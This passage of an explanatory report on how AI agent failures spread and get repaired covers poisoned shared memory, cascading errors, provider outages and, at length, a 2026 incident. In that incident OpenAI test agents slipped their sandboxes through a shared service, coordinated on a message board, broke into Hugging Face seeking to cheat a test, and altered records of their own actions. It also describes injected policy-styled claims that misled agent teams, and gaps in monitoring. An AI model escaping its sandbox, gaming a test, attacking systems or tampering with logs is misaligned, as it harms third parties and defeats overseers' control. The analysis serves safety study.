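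If all 200 agents belong to one company, the failure may stay inside it. It becomes systemic when many organisations rely on the same store. If 40 insurers used the same fraud database and it wrongly listed a garage, the garage's customers could not escape the error by switching insurer. One advantage of a shared store is that its owner can check and correct an entry in one place, provided other systems have not already copied it or acted on it.

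Shared memory can leak information or spread errors even without an attacker. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of a research group whose agent saves one scientist's preferred methods in a common "playbook". When a colleague asks what the group is doing, the agent may reveal unpublished work. The agent could also apply a rule that suits one team to another team's work, where it is wrong. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes simulated tests in which agents disclosed one user's entries to another because they searched a common pool. Keeping each user's entries in a separate store prevented this, as did checking who owned each entry before using it.

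Shared memory also brings the problems of large databases, such as keeping copies consistent and updates in order, as *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) points out. Suppose one agent corrects the garage's account at 10:00, but another, working from a copy it read at 9:00, saves the old number at 10:05. If the system keeps the last value saved, the old number replaces the correction and has a more recent date, which is the kind of cue that misled the larger models in Hu and Ramachandran's tests.

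Jiang and colleagues propose that an entry should become available to everyone without further checks only after enough different users have approved it. If nobody disputes a bad entry, their limit on the chance that it gets through is:

*(1 − q)^(N − f)*

Here *q* is the chance that an honest reviewer spots the problem, *N* is the number of approvals required, and *f* is the number of reviewers the attacker controls. With *q* = 0.8, *N* = 10 and *f* = 2, the limit is 0.2⁸, or about 1 in 390,000. Disputed entries go to a panel, which adds a risk that requiring more approvals does not reduce. For the reviewers Jiang and colleagues assumed, the total limit was about 0.9% per attempt. In a live test with AI reviewers, none of 12 planted entries won general approval, but the attacks were direct. Jiang and colleagues have not machine-checked the proofs for this shared part.

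The figure of 1 in 390,000 assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently. If all eight honest reviewers are copies of one model and miss the same 20% of bad entries, a bad entry has a 20% chance of being approved. Later users then receive the approved entry with no further check.

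## Can failures be stopped and repaired in time?

Stopping a faulty AI system can take minutes once someone knows it has a problem. Noticing the problem and undoing its effects can take far longer, and some effects are permanent. Repair here means stopping a failure, undoing or compensating for its effects, and removing its cause.

Suppose a fraudulent email has put a thief's account number into the memory of the insurer's agent, which uses it to pay a large chain of garages. The insurer has to get through six steps:

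| Step | What the insurer does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Notices that the garages are not receiving their money | Every payment goes through without an error message |
| Locate | Traces the payments to the false memory entry | The entry no longer shows which email it came from |
| Stop | Suspends the agent's payments | Other agents keep using the same entry |
| Undo or compensate | Asks the bank to return the money, or pays the garages again | The thief has already withdrawn it |
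| Remove the cause | Deletes the entry and everything derived from it | An old summary still contains the number |
| Confirm the fix | Makes a test request and checks which account the agent picks | The test does not happen to retrieve the old summary |

### Why detection time often dominates

If harm occurs at a steady rate until the fix is in place, then:

*harmful events = events per hour × (hours to detect + hours to fix)*

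If a system makes six wrong payments an hour, and the problem takes 24 hours to detect and another 2 to fix, it makes 6 × 26 = 156 wrong payments. Halving the fix time would prevent 6 of them, while halving the detection time would prevent 72.

The insurer can also stop the harm before it understands the cause. If it suspends payments five minutes after detection and repairs the memory during the suspension, the total falls to about 145. This reduces the total more than halving the fix time would, but most of the damage has already happened by the time payments stop.

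Detection matters most here only because it takes the longest. In other cases, such as when a fix has to reach millions of computers, installing the fix can take longer than detecting the fault.

### Errors that agents notice but do not repair

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents worked together on research questions or programming. Anthropic's Claude read each log in full and recorded where the earliest error that led to the failure occurred. In the 88 runs from the larger of two collections, this error occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run. The median gap between the error and the failure becoming visible was 67% of the run's length.

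In 68 of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 41 of these runs, no agent mentioned that evidence, and in another 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

Agents or tools flagged a problem in 29 runs. There was some response in 34 runs, usually a new plan or another attempt, but none fully removed the error. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the problem came back in another form.

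Agents may still repair some of their mistakes. The sample contains only failed runs, and Wang and colleagues traced only errors whose effects lasted to the end, so errors that agents fixed in time are missing from the count.

Even people with the whole log can struggle to locate a fault. In 25 of 58 runs of one system, the model supplier's content filter blocked the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The original labellers blamed a different agent in 21 of these runs, but improving that agent would not have prevented the crash.

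Claude also judged which safeguards could have observed the error and reached the affected part of the system:

| Safeguard | Share of failed runs it could have reached |
|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads evidence the agents did not use | 74% |
| Task and limits fixed clearly at the start | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the outside world before acting | 43% |
| Rules for ending a run that is stuck | 40% |
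| Record of where stored facts came from | 38% |
| Human review | 33% |
| Software tests | 21% |

Returning the agent to its state just before the error would have fixed the problem in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the restored agent would have made the same error again.

Nobody reran the agents with these safeguards in place, so the percentages are upper estimates of what each safeguard could do. The labels are also uncertain. Claude placed the error within one step of an earlier human label in 59% of the 88 runs, although the two labels were answers to slightly different questions.

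### What can be rolled back?

Restoring an agent's own state does not undo the changes it has made elsewhere. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where to find some files. The agent changed the name on its own account to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Resetting the agent would have left the account with the wrong name.

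Software can reverse a change to a file or database if it has kept the old version. Reversing a payment is harder because the payer needs the recipient or a bank to return the money, and a transfer that the bank could cancel in the morning may have settled by the afternoon. Correcting a wrong email does not undo what the reader did in the meantime. A company that leaks passwords can replace them, but if it leaks medical histories, it cannot give customers new ones or make strangers delete their copies.

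Rolling an agent back can cause new harm. An agent restored to an earlier point may have no record of a payment it has already made, and may make it again. Ordinary payment software prevents this by attaching a unique key to each request, so that the bank can ignore repeats. An agent writes its request afresh each time, so the second request may differ from the first and carry a different key.

### Waiting before acting on a memory

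Since some actions cannot be undone, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, make the agent wait until the software has checked what it believes. They borrow the idea of a transaction from databases, where a group of changes takes effect only after it has passed certain checks. Suppose a support agent looks up an order and learns that the customer qualifies for a refund:

1. The software saves this belief as tentative, with a record of its source. Other agents normally cannot see it yet.
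2. Before committing the belief, the software checks that its source is reliable enough and that it is still in date. It also checks for conflicts with newer or more authoritative entries, and for links to entries that someone has withdrawn.
3. Until the belief is committed or dropped, the software blocks irreversible actions such as refunds and outgoing emails.
4. If the belief later proves wrong, the software follows the recorded links to everything the agent derived from it. It withdraws the derived beliefs and sets summaries aside for rebuilding. It marks reversible actions for compensation and logs irreversible ones as "leaked".

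Li and colleagues compared MemTX with eight other methods on 90 tasks of their own design, using five models. MemTX came first with four of the models. With the fifth and strongest, GPT-5.5, MemTX scored 76% and another method 78%, a statistical tie. But MemTX's checks still helped GPT-5.5 in a separate test of 24 refund cases. With MemTX, it completed all 24 without harm, while with the other method it completed half and took an irreversible action based on a wrong value in a quarter.

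A program also examined 5.5 million states of a small version of the system and found no violation of the system's rules. But even the strictest rule requires only that the memory contain at least one fully checked belief before an irreversible action, and that belief need not be related to the action. The main tests with models used an even weaker rule.

Agents also got round the checks without trying to. In one group of harder cases, they copied private information into a shared summary without recording where it came from, and MemTX and all eight alternatives failed every case. In another group, the software correctly rejected an outdated entry because it had arrived late, but the agent tried again in a new transaction, where the entry no longer counted as late. When MemTX marks an action for compensation, it only logs that this is needed, so someone still has to recover any money sent.

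### Removing bad memories and keeping good ones

A repair can also fail by deleting too much. If the insurer's agent deletes every note about the garages, it removes the thief's account number but also loses the agreed discounts. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured both deleting too little and deleting too much, using 310 cases and 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. After content had been planted in an agent's memory, they asked the agent to clean up without telling it which entry was bad.

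On average, the agents removed the bad memory in 86.3% of cases, kept all the good ones in 62.5%, and did both in 56.1%. So in about a third of the cases where an agent removed the bad memory, it also lost at least one good memory. A company that already knows which memory is bad would probably do better, since these agents had to find it themselves.

The harness, the software surrounding the model, made a large difference. With the A-MEM memory system and the same three models, agents made a clean repair in 88% to 93% of cases in the OpenClaw harness and 21% to 49% in the Hermes harness, depending on the model. An AI judge scored the results and agreed with human labels about 91% of the time, so judging errors alone are unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

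A gentler method keeps a withdrawn entry but marks it as no longer valid, which preserves a history for auditors. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether the mark stops agents from acting on the entry. They gave five memory systems a withdrawn policy that allowed something harmful, such as sending personal data to outside companies, and a current policy that forbade it. Nine models then made decisions in nine such scenarios.

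Two set-ups, Graphiti with its default settings and mem0 with a protective setting switched off, returned both policies and always ranked the withdrawn one first in the search results. The models received the text of both policies without the mark, so they could not identify the current one.

| Defence | Unsafe actions in the two set-ups |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Telling the model to ignore outdated facts | 37.2% |
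| Checking the action the model chose | 18.1% |
| Filtering out withdrawn entries before the model sees them | 0% |

The filter worked in all 1,620 trials, but it depends on the old policy being marked. When Shen and colleagues announced the change of policy in ordinary prose, as a company might, three of the five systems did not mark the old policy in any of the nine scenarios. Graphiti marked it in four. Zep, which uses the same engine, marked it in six but did not pass the mark on to the application.

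A guard built for such cases looks for contradictions between entries and hides the older one. When an entry had no date, an early version guessed its age from its position in the search results. On one store it hid the current policy and kept the withdrawn one, which raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 100%. Repeating an ordinary request would have exposed this error, but checking that the guard was running would not.

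### Withdrawing a model or patching software

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can return all its customers to an earlier version at once, but it cannot recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Reverting does not undo what the newer version has already done, and it brings back any faults that version had fixed. Customers also need to retest their agents, because how safely an agent behaves depends on the combination of model and scaffold.

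Repair is slower when thousands of organisations must each install the fix. PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, had this problem in October 2026. Two flaws, known as PHP2Shell, let attackers run their own code on a web server without logging in. The flaws were in ordinary software, but AI helped researchers find a way to exploit them.

Most of the delay in fixing the PHP bugs came after researchers found them in 2024. Nobody fixed them at first because they did not seem exploitable, according to Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*. After the security company Calif built working attacks, the PHP Foundation spent months quietly getting fixes to the largest web hosts, so that many servers would be safe before attackers learned the details.

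Alspach (2026) reported in *5 Things To Know About 'Critical' PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* that details of the PHP vulnerabilities leaked before the planned announcement. PHP released the fixes to everyone on 21 October, four days after Amazon recorded an attempted attack. Kelly (2026) wrote in *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* that security agencies told operators to install the fixes or take their systems offline. Organisations around the world rushed to respond, according to Irei (2026) in *PHP2Shell postmortem*.

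According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), many operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the fix, and how to tell whether it had been installed.

SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that attackers exploited the flaws, but that mass attacks did not follow at first. Whittaker also saw no initial wave of mass hacking by 30 October. He credits the early distribution of fixes, and also luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit. We cannot tell from this case how much each contributed.

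In an invented example, 600 of 1,000 servers get the fix before the announcement, 300 get it one day after, and 100 get it 60 days after. The head start cuts the number exposed on the first day from 1,000 to 400. But when the days of exposure are added up across all servers, the slowest 100 account for 6,000 of the 6,300 days, or 95%. At the end of October, Whittaker reported that millions of websites and servers still lacked the fix.

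The first fix did not end the problem. On 23 October PHP warned of another flaw, which affected only unusual set-ups, and recommended switching off one feature until the next routine release, according to The Hacker News' *PHP Warns of Another Unpatched RCE Risk* (2026). *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) describes a further flaw, a month later, that reopened the original route of attack. Confirming a fix therefore means testing for other ways to reach the same weakness, as well as checking that the original attack no longer works.

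### Is an off switch enough?

Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that turning an AI system off is a practical and effective safeguard in many settings. But it works only if people notice the danger in time, can reach the parts that cause it, and can stop them without creating a greater hazard.

They give several reasons why these conditions may fail. People or other software may already have acted on the system's outputs, so switching it off prevents further harm but doesn't undo earlier harm. The activity may run across several companies and countries, and some parts may continue after others stop. An organisation may also depend on the system so heavily that it hesitates to switch it off. If the insurer's agent handles every claim and the clerks who used to do so have left, switching it off means no claims get paid.

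One proposal is to keep an alternative ready in case an AI system has to be stopped: an independent fallback system, staff who still know the work, and a changeover that the organisation has practised. Automatic limits can also suspend an agent at a warning sign, before anyone understands what is wrong. The argument for these measures is based on how such systems are built, without measurements of how well fallbacks perform. Their main weakness is cost, because a company must pay for spare staff and drills even in years when nothing goes wrong. The fallback must also be truly independent, since a second supplier that uses the same model may fail on the same cases.

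A good fallback also lets a company act sooner. Suppose a warning, which may be false, indicates that the insurer's agent is doing €10,000 of damage an hour. If suspending the agent costs €5,000 an hour in lost service, suspension pays off on average only when the warning is more than 50% likely to be right. If clerks and a simpler program can take over at a cost of €500 an hour, that threshold falls to 5%. The insurer can then suspend the agent on the first complaint from a garage, instead of letting it run for a day while someone investigates.

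## How do local failures spread through many systems?

A local failure can become systemic in two ways. In a cascade, errors pass from one system to the next, as when an insurer's agent sends a wrong repair order to a garage and the garage's agent then buys the wrong parts. In a common-cause failure, many systems fail together because they rely on the same faulty model, provider or data.

Cascades and shared faults need different defences. Checking incoming messages can stop a cascade, but it does nothing about a fault that every company already has.

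### How far does a cascade run?

Suppose each wrong output reaches four other systems, and each of them accepts it with probability 0.2. One error then causes 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 new errors on average, those cause 0.64, and so on. If *m* is the average number of new errors per error, and *m* is below 1:

*expected total = 1 + m + m² + m³ + ... = 1 ÷ (1 − m)*

If each error causes an average of *m* = 0.8 new errors, the expected total is 5, including the first. If the probability of acceptance rises to 0.3, *m* becomes 1.2, and the average number of new errors grows by 20% at each step until something limits it, such as when a person intervenes or no systems are left for the error to reach.

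| Chance of acceptance | New errors per error | Expected total | Chance that the chain dies out by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.48 | 1.9 | 100% |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 5 | 100% |
| 0.24 | 0.96 | 25 | 100% |
| 0.30 | 1.20 | No limit | About 60% |

Near the threshold, a small change in the chance of acceptance greatly changes the expected total. Raising the chance from 0.20 to 0.24 increases the total from 5 to 25. A check that then halves the chance to 0.12 cuts the total to about 2.

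Even at 0.3, about 60% of chains die out, because the first few errors may, by chance, convince nobody. Three chains in a row would all die out about one time in five, so a company that has seen a few errors die out can't conclude that it is safe from a large cascade.

The model assumes that each system accepts or rejects an error independently of the others. If every system runs the same AI model and reacts identically, a 0.2 chance of acceptance means that one error in five spreads to every connected system and the other four do not spread at all. The first error still causes 0.8 new errors on average, but an average below 1 no longer keeps the chain of errors short.

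The model also assumes that every system has the same number of connections, although a few may have far more than the rest. It leaves out overlap, so it can't represent an agent that finds a false claim more convincing after hearing it from two sources. It also assumes that each wrong output does damage only once, although an agent that holds a false belief may keep repeating it.

### Planted errors in teams of agents

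Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, use a fuller model in which an agent stays wrong until it recovers. According to this model, an error grows at first if:

*β × ρ > δ*

In each round, a wrong agent convinces a neighbour with probability *β* and recovers with probability *δ*. The network's spectral radius, *ρ*, measures how strongly messages circulate. It is 4 in a group of five agents who all read each other's messages.

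With *β* = 0.2, the left side is again 0.8. Dividing this by the recovery rate *δ* gives roughly the number of new errors each wrong agent causes before it recovers. If agents always recover after one round, each causes 0.8 new errors and the error dies out. If recovery takes two rounds on average, each causes 1.6 and the error grows, even though no agent has become easier to convince. When Xie and colleagues fitted the model to logs from their main attack experiment, they estimated a recovery rate of 2% per step or less.

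The condition never predicts growth in a one-way chain, because no message returns to an earlier agent and *ρ* is therefore zero. Yet an error can still pass down the whole chain. Xie and colleagues describe their risk indicator as a heuristic and do not offer it as a calibrated prediction.

Researchers tested six popular frameworks for building teams of agents. The teams had three or four agents each, including a reviewer or a quality-assurance agent. The researchers gave the agent that started the work instructions containing a plausible but outdated notice about a data source that had moved. In five frameworks, every agent came to rely on the notice, and in the sixth, LangChain, 89% did.

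How far an error spread depended on where it started. In two frameworks where a manager agent coordinates the workers, an error planted in the manager reached the whole team. When the same error was planted in a worker, the average infection rates were only 16% and 10%.

The full spread in five frameworks is weaker evidence about ordinary mistakes than it may seem, because developers build agents to follow their instructions. How official a false claim looked made more difference than the mere presence of an error. When Xie and colleagues inserted a false claim as a plain message, it corrupted the final result in almost no runs in nearly every setting. When they presented it as company policy or an urgent security fix, it succeeded in at least 77% of runs in five frameworks and in 32% to 52% in the sixth, CrewAI.

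### Stopping the spread

Xie and colleagues then placed software between the agents. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with facts it has already confirmed. It lets supported claims through. If a message contains a contradiction, the software returns it to the sender for rewriting. Claims that it can't settle receive a warning label or a further check, depending on how strict the setting is.

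The table gives averages over three frameworks and three kinds of attack. Tokens are the word fragments a model processes, and their number largely determines the cost.

| Defence | Runs without a corrupted result | Runs with a usable, uncorrupted result | Tokens per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent rereads its own message | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| A guardrail judges whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
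| Claim checking, fastest setting | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Claim checking, strictest setting | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |

The guardrail prevented many corrupted results, largely by stopping the work from producing any result. Claim checking let the work continue, but its strictest setting used almost three times as many tokens as its fastest and gained only five points.

Detection made almost no difference without blocking. With blocking switched off, 3% of runs avoided a corrupted result, compared with 2% with no defence, even though the checks used nearly five times as many tokens. This fits the failed runs described earlier, in which agents noticed evidence of an error and carried on.

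Some results were weaker than the averages. When an attack on the LangGraph framework was disguised as a security fix, even the strictest setting protected only 77% of runs. The checker could also consult a knowledge base that Xie and colleagues had built, but a company may not have an equally good reference for its own facts.

### Predicting spread from single agents

A company would like to know how far an error could travel before it connects its agents. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, propose a method for predicting this:

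1. Run the same question twice, once normally and once with a planted error.
2. Have an AI judge score how much the error changed what each agent received and what it produced.
3. Repeat this, by default with 100 samples, to estimate how much of a change each agent passes on.
4. Combine the estimates along every path from the planted error to the final answer.

Suppose a research agent passes on 50% of a factual error and an editing agent passes on 80% of what it receives. That path carries 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the error. If a second path carries 10%, the predicted effect on the answer is 40% + 10% = 50%. The full method uses matrices instead of single percentages because one kind of error can turn into another.

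Across three Qwen models and six ways of organising a team, the predicted and measured rankings had an average correlation of 0.84, where 1 is perfect. A simpler method that related the planted error directly to the final answer reached 0.47. But the new method was only slightly better at predicting the size of the effect: it was off by 0.22 to 0.24 on average, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the simpler method. It is therefore useful for identifying which arrangement spreads errors most, but much less useful for estimating how much damage to expect. Its scores measure changes in content, not the probability of a failure.

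The method can also help locate a fault. After Yu and colleagues disabled one agent, the method identified that agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for picking the agent whose work had changed most. In a separate repair test, intact teams had an accuracy of 32%, and disabling agents' functions cut it to about 17%. Restoring the instructions of the one agent that the method selected raised it to 31%. Because accuracy was low even in intact teams, the results may not apply to stronger models.

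In the experiments, a factual error given to one agent lowered accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points, depending on the model. The same error in the input that all the agents shared lowered it by 16 to 27 points. When the error was in the shared input, more agents received it directly and fewer had correct information to contradict it.

*From Spark to Fire* reported full spread, and Yu and colleagues found a small loss from a single agent's error, but the two experiments measured different things. The first counted agents that relied on a notice from a trusted source, while the second counted wrong final answers in teams where the other agents still received the original input.

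### Dependence on a few providers

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages on the morning of 3 September 2026. Single outages are common, but *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) called it unusual for all three to go down at once.

Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives the companies' explanations. OpenAI blamed a routing error and applied a fix after about 34 minutes, though a second period of errors followed. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem. Some Grok services were disrupted for about three and a half hours. Grok's developer, SpaceXAI, confirmed an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to "impacted compute partners", presumably other companies that use the centre.

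Xinhua found no public confirmation that the three outages shared a cause, and OpenAI's explanation suggests that at least its first disruption was separate. The overlap could be a coincidence or the result of shared infrastructure. It could also be partly a cascade, if users who left one failed service overloaded another. The affected services recovered within hours, and neither news report describes harm beyond the loss of access.

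The episode still shows why a company should not assume that its backup will work when its main provider fails. Suppose the insurer's main provider and its backup are each down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down together for about 13 minutes a year. That rises to about 9 hours if a fifth of each provider's downtime comes from a data centre they share. The insurer may not know about that data centre, because its contracts are with the two providers.

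Financial authorities have been warning about such dependence since at least 2024. The Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2025), an international body that monitors the financial system, lists criticality, concentration and substitutability among the vulnerabilities to watch. A service is critical if important work stops without it. It is concentrated if many institutions buy it from the same few suppliers, and hard to substitute if they can't switch quickly. A tool that summarises meetings may be highly concentrated but not critical.

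The FSB also found that dependence on outside suppliers is particularly hard to monitor, partly because data are limited and AI systems lack transparency. As a result, regulators may not know how many banks would lose an important function if one AI provider failed.

Financial institutions could also act alike while every service works normally. According to *Financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, a summary from the Bank for International Settlements, wide use of similar models and training data could make markets move together. A second supplier would keep the insurer running through an outage, but it might offer little protection against this risk if its model reacts to news the same way as the first supplier's.

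### When agents from different companies interact

The two routes can combine without any agent making an error. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report that Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues prepared for the Australian government in August 2026, describes how this could happen in a market such as insurance. One insurer cuts its price slightly, and shopping agents acting for many customers all switch to it at once. The insurer raises its price in response to the surge. The agents then move to the next-cheapest insurer, which raises its price too, and the cycle continues.

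Something similar has happened with older technology. Reid and colleagues cite the 2010 "Flash Crash", when American shares temporarily lost about $1 trillion in value. Algorithmic trading, without language models, was one suspected contributor.

Their framework separates settings by who governs the agents. When one company runs all of them, it can inspect and stop any agent. When several companies connect agents under shared rules, each controls only its own, and usually can't see how the others work or reverse a deal alone. On the open internet there may be no shared rules, and a company may not know who is behind the agent it is dealing with. The available controls depend on the setting:

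| Control | Effect on spread | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed forms for messages between agents | Makes missing or malformed information easier to reject | One company internally; a shared platform between companies |
| Checking the final result against the original request | Catches errors that no single agent was responsible for noticing | The company running the agents |
| Different models for different agents | Makes it less likely that all accept the same error | Each company, for its own agents |
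| A delay before transactions take effect | Leaves time to intervene | The operator of the market or platform |
| Automatic pauses when many agents act alike | Limits how far a surge can go | The operator of the market or platform |
| Shared incident reports | Lets other companies look for the same fault | The participants, by agreement |

Reid and colleagues present these as options but do not measure how much each one reduces risk. Some have clear limits. A fixed form would accept the thief's account number from the earlier example, because it looks like any other account number. Two companies may also interpret a field such as "deadline" differently.

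Using different models is not a complete defence either. In the AI Village, a public experiment with agents from several developers, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people in mid-2025. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it over four days, even though people repeatedly told them it was not real.

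### Laboratory teams and real institutions

Laboratory experiments show that language models can pass errors to each other, and that assigning some models to review the work may not stop this. But the experiments are weak evidence of how far an error would spread between real institutions, because each agent typically has only a few teammates and one short task. Real institutions also have ways to absorb or catch errors that can limit their spread. For example, an insurer has financial reserves, garages complain when they aren't paid, and staff may be able to phone a supplier whose messages look odd.

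The delay at each hand-off can matter as much as the chance of accepting an error. Suppose there is one error at first, each error causes an average of 1.2 new ones, and staff discover the problem and correct everything after 24 hours. If there are enough systems to reach, the average total by then is about 470 errors when each hand-off takes one hour, but only about 7 when each takes six hours.

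Real institutions could also do worse than a laboratory team, because they have many more connections and may skip checks that cost money. There is little direct evidence either way, because few companies have yet connected their agents on purpose. Reid and colleagues interviewed a selection of companies and found that deliberate coordination between agents was still rare in mid-2026, apart from coding tools that create helpers for parts of a task.

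The buffers may shrink as that changes. If an insurer replaces a daily batch of payments with agents that settle claims within minutes, people have much less time to notice a mistake, even if the agents make fewer mistakes than the clerks did.

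## What do incidents in deployed systems show?

Incidents show that serious harm can depend on both a model's behaviour and its surroundings, so changing either might have prevented it. They are much weaker evidence of how often failures happen, because people outside the companies don't know how many tasks agents carry out, and nobody knows how many failures go unnoticed.

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was putting through a cybersecurity test worked together to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for ways to cheat on the test. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers already used. No customer had deployed these agents, but Hugging Face's systems were live, and there are unusually detailed accounts of the failure.

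### Which safeguards were missing?

The agents ran without several safeguards that OpenAI uses elsewhere. The company gave its view of what each would have done in two documents in August, OpenAI's technical report and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

| Safeguard | Why it was missing | What OpenAI says it would have done |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor that reads agents' written reasoning and actions | It covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these tests | Alerted security staff more than a day before the breach |
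| Standard product instructions and scaffold | The test used a simpler research set-up | Made attacks on infrastructure up to 100 times rarer, or more |
| Second model that reviews risky actions before they run | OpenAI uses it in products, not in this test | Flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it tried |
| Filters against dangerous cybersecurity work | OpenAI switched them off to measure the models' full ability | Flagged the agents' output as unsafe |

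OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the filters, since a test cannot measure how well a model does cybersecurity tasks if the model refuses them. That reason does not apply to the monitor, which can run during a test without changing the result.

The claim about the monitor refers to the version OpenAI was running in August, after the company had used the incident to improve its detection of this kind of behaviour. The July version might have done worse. An alert also helps only if somebody stops the test. On 27 June, security staff traced suspicious network activity to the same kind of test, saw that agents were leaving each other messages, and advised that the test did not need to stop.

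### How did isolation and task design contribute?

OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access. But the agents needed to install software, and they all did so through one internal service. That service could reach the internet, which gave the agents a possible way out of their sandboxes. It also did not hide one user's activity from other users, which linked the agents to each other.

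The tasks gave the agents a reason to look for one. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of those were probably impossible, because the software flaw that the agent had to use could not produce the required result. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

The impossibility of the tasks may not explain all of that difference. Agents worked longer on hard tasks, and OpenAI found that the more agents reasoned, the more likely they were to join the message board. Whatever the cause, they had no good way to give up. OpenAI says it now rewards models that recognise a broken task and stop or ask for help.

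The agents also kept going because they misunderstood the scoring. Most had already worked out the answers they needed to submit, but they had read the test's published description and expected a grader to check how they got those answers. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack on Hugging Face could not have improved their scores.

### How long did detection take?

OpenAI had signs of trouble about seven weeks before it understood them:

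| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | Security staff investigate an alert and let the test continue |
| 5–7 July | Staff rebuild the shared service after an outage, and testing resumes |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which then cuts them off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach |
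| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data are affected |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach and tells Hugging Face |

Agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face early on 11 July. The decisive alert came about 199 hours later, and OpenAI staff began stopping the test five and a half hours after that, so detection accounted for 97% of the delay. Hugging Face had already shut the agents out by then. The delay did more harm to OpenAI, where agents went on to gain administrator access to a group of the company's research computers.

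The leaders of the July response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. They fixed a fault in the shared service, and testing resumed. Singh compares this with the decisions before the Challenger space shuttle disaster. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that each time a technical problem was judged tolerable, the next one became easier to accept. Singh argues that repairing the service was not sufficient reason for OpenAI to restart the whole test.

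### What did OpenAI repair?

The repair in early July erased the agents' messages and closed one way for them to gain more access. It did not remove the impossible tasks or the shared service, or close the gap in monitoring, and agents set up a new message board the day after testing resumed.

The second repair was much more extensive. OpenAI blocked the test, removed the shared service from the test environment and rebuilt the computers that the agents had taken over. By 25 July, it had stopped all training and use of the main model. It has since put two separate layers of network controls around high-risk work. Monitors must now cover all training and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If staff receive a severe alert and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

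### What could outside investigators see?

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, and one from Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. Their findings appeared in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists what METR had earlier said a full investigation would need, which was considerably more than the three researchers got:

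| Needed for a full investigation | Available in this one |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main research model |
| Complete transcripts of the agents' work | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them missing a little |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Ability to search the training data | None, since training was outside the agreed scope |
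| Possibly weeks or months | Six days on OpenAI's premises |

OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, which left out the warning in late May and the later break-in at OpenAI itself. It also excluded the effectiveness of safeguards and of the planned repairs, so the outside researchers could not check OpenAI's claims about what its monitor would have caught or whether the repairs would work.

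Some of the evidence was unreliable too. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, agents had altered part of the record of their own actions. The alterations METR found were small, obvious tests, and it saw no sign that agents had hidden anything important this way, but a successful alteration would be hard to detect. The researchers also had too much text to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to do most of the analysis. It made errors that took them some time to notice, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was examining.

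METR's researchers traced a random sample of messages back to their senders and estimated that their transcripts covered a little over 90% of activity on the main message board. Their account of what the agents did is therefore better supported than anyone's account of why OpenAI did not stop them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends deciding before an incident which records developers should keep and give to investigators on request.

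### Did the agents or the company cause it?

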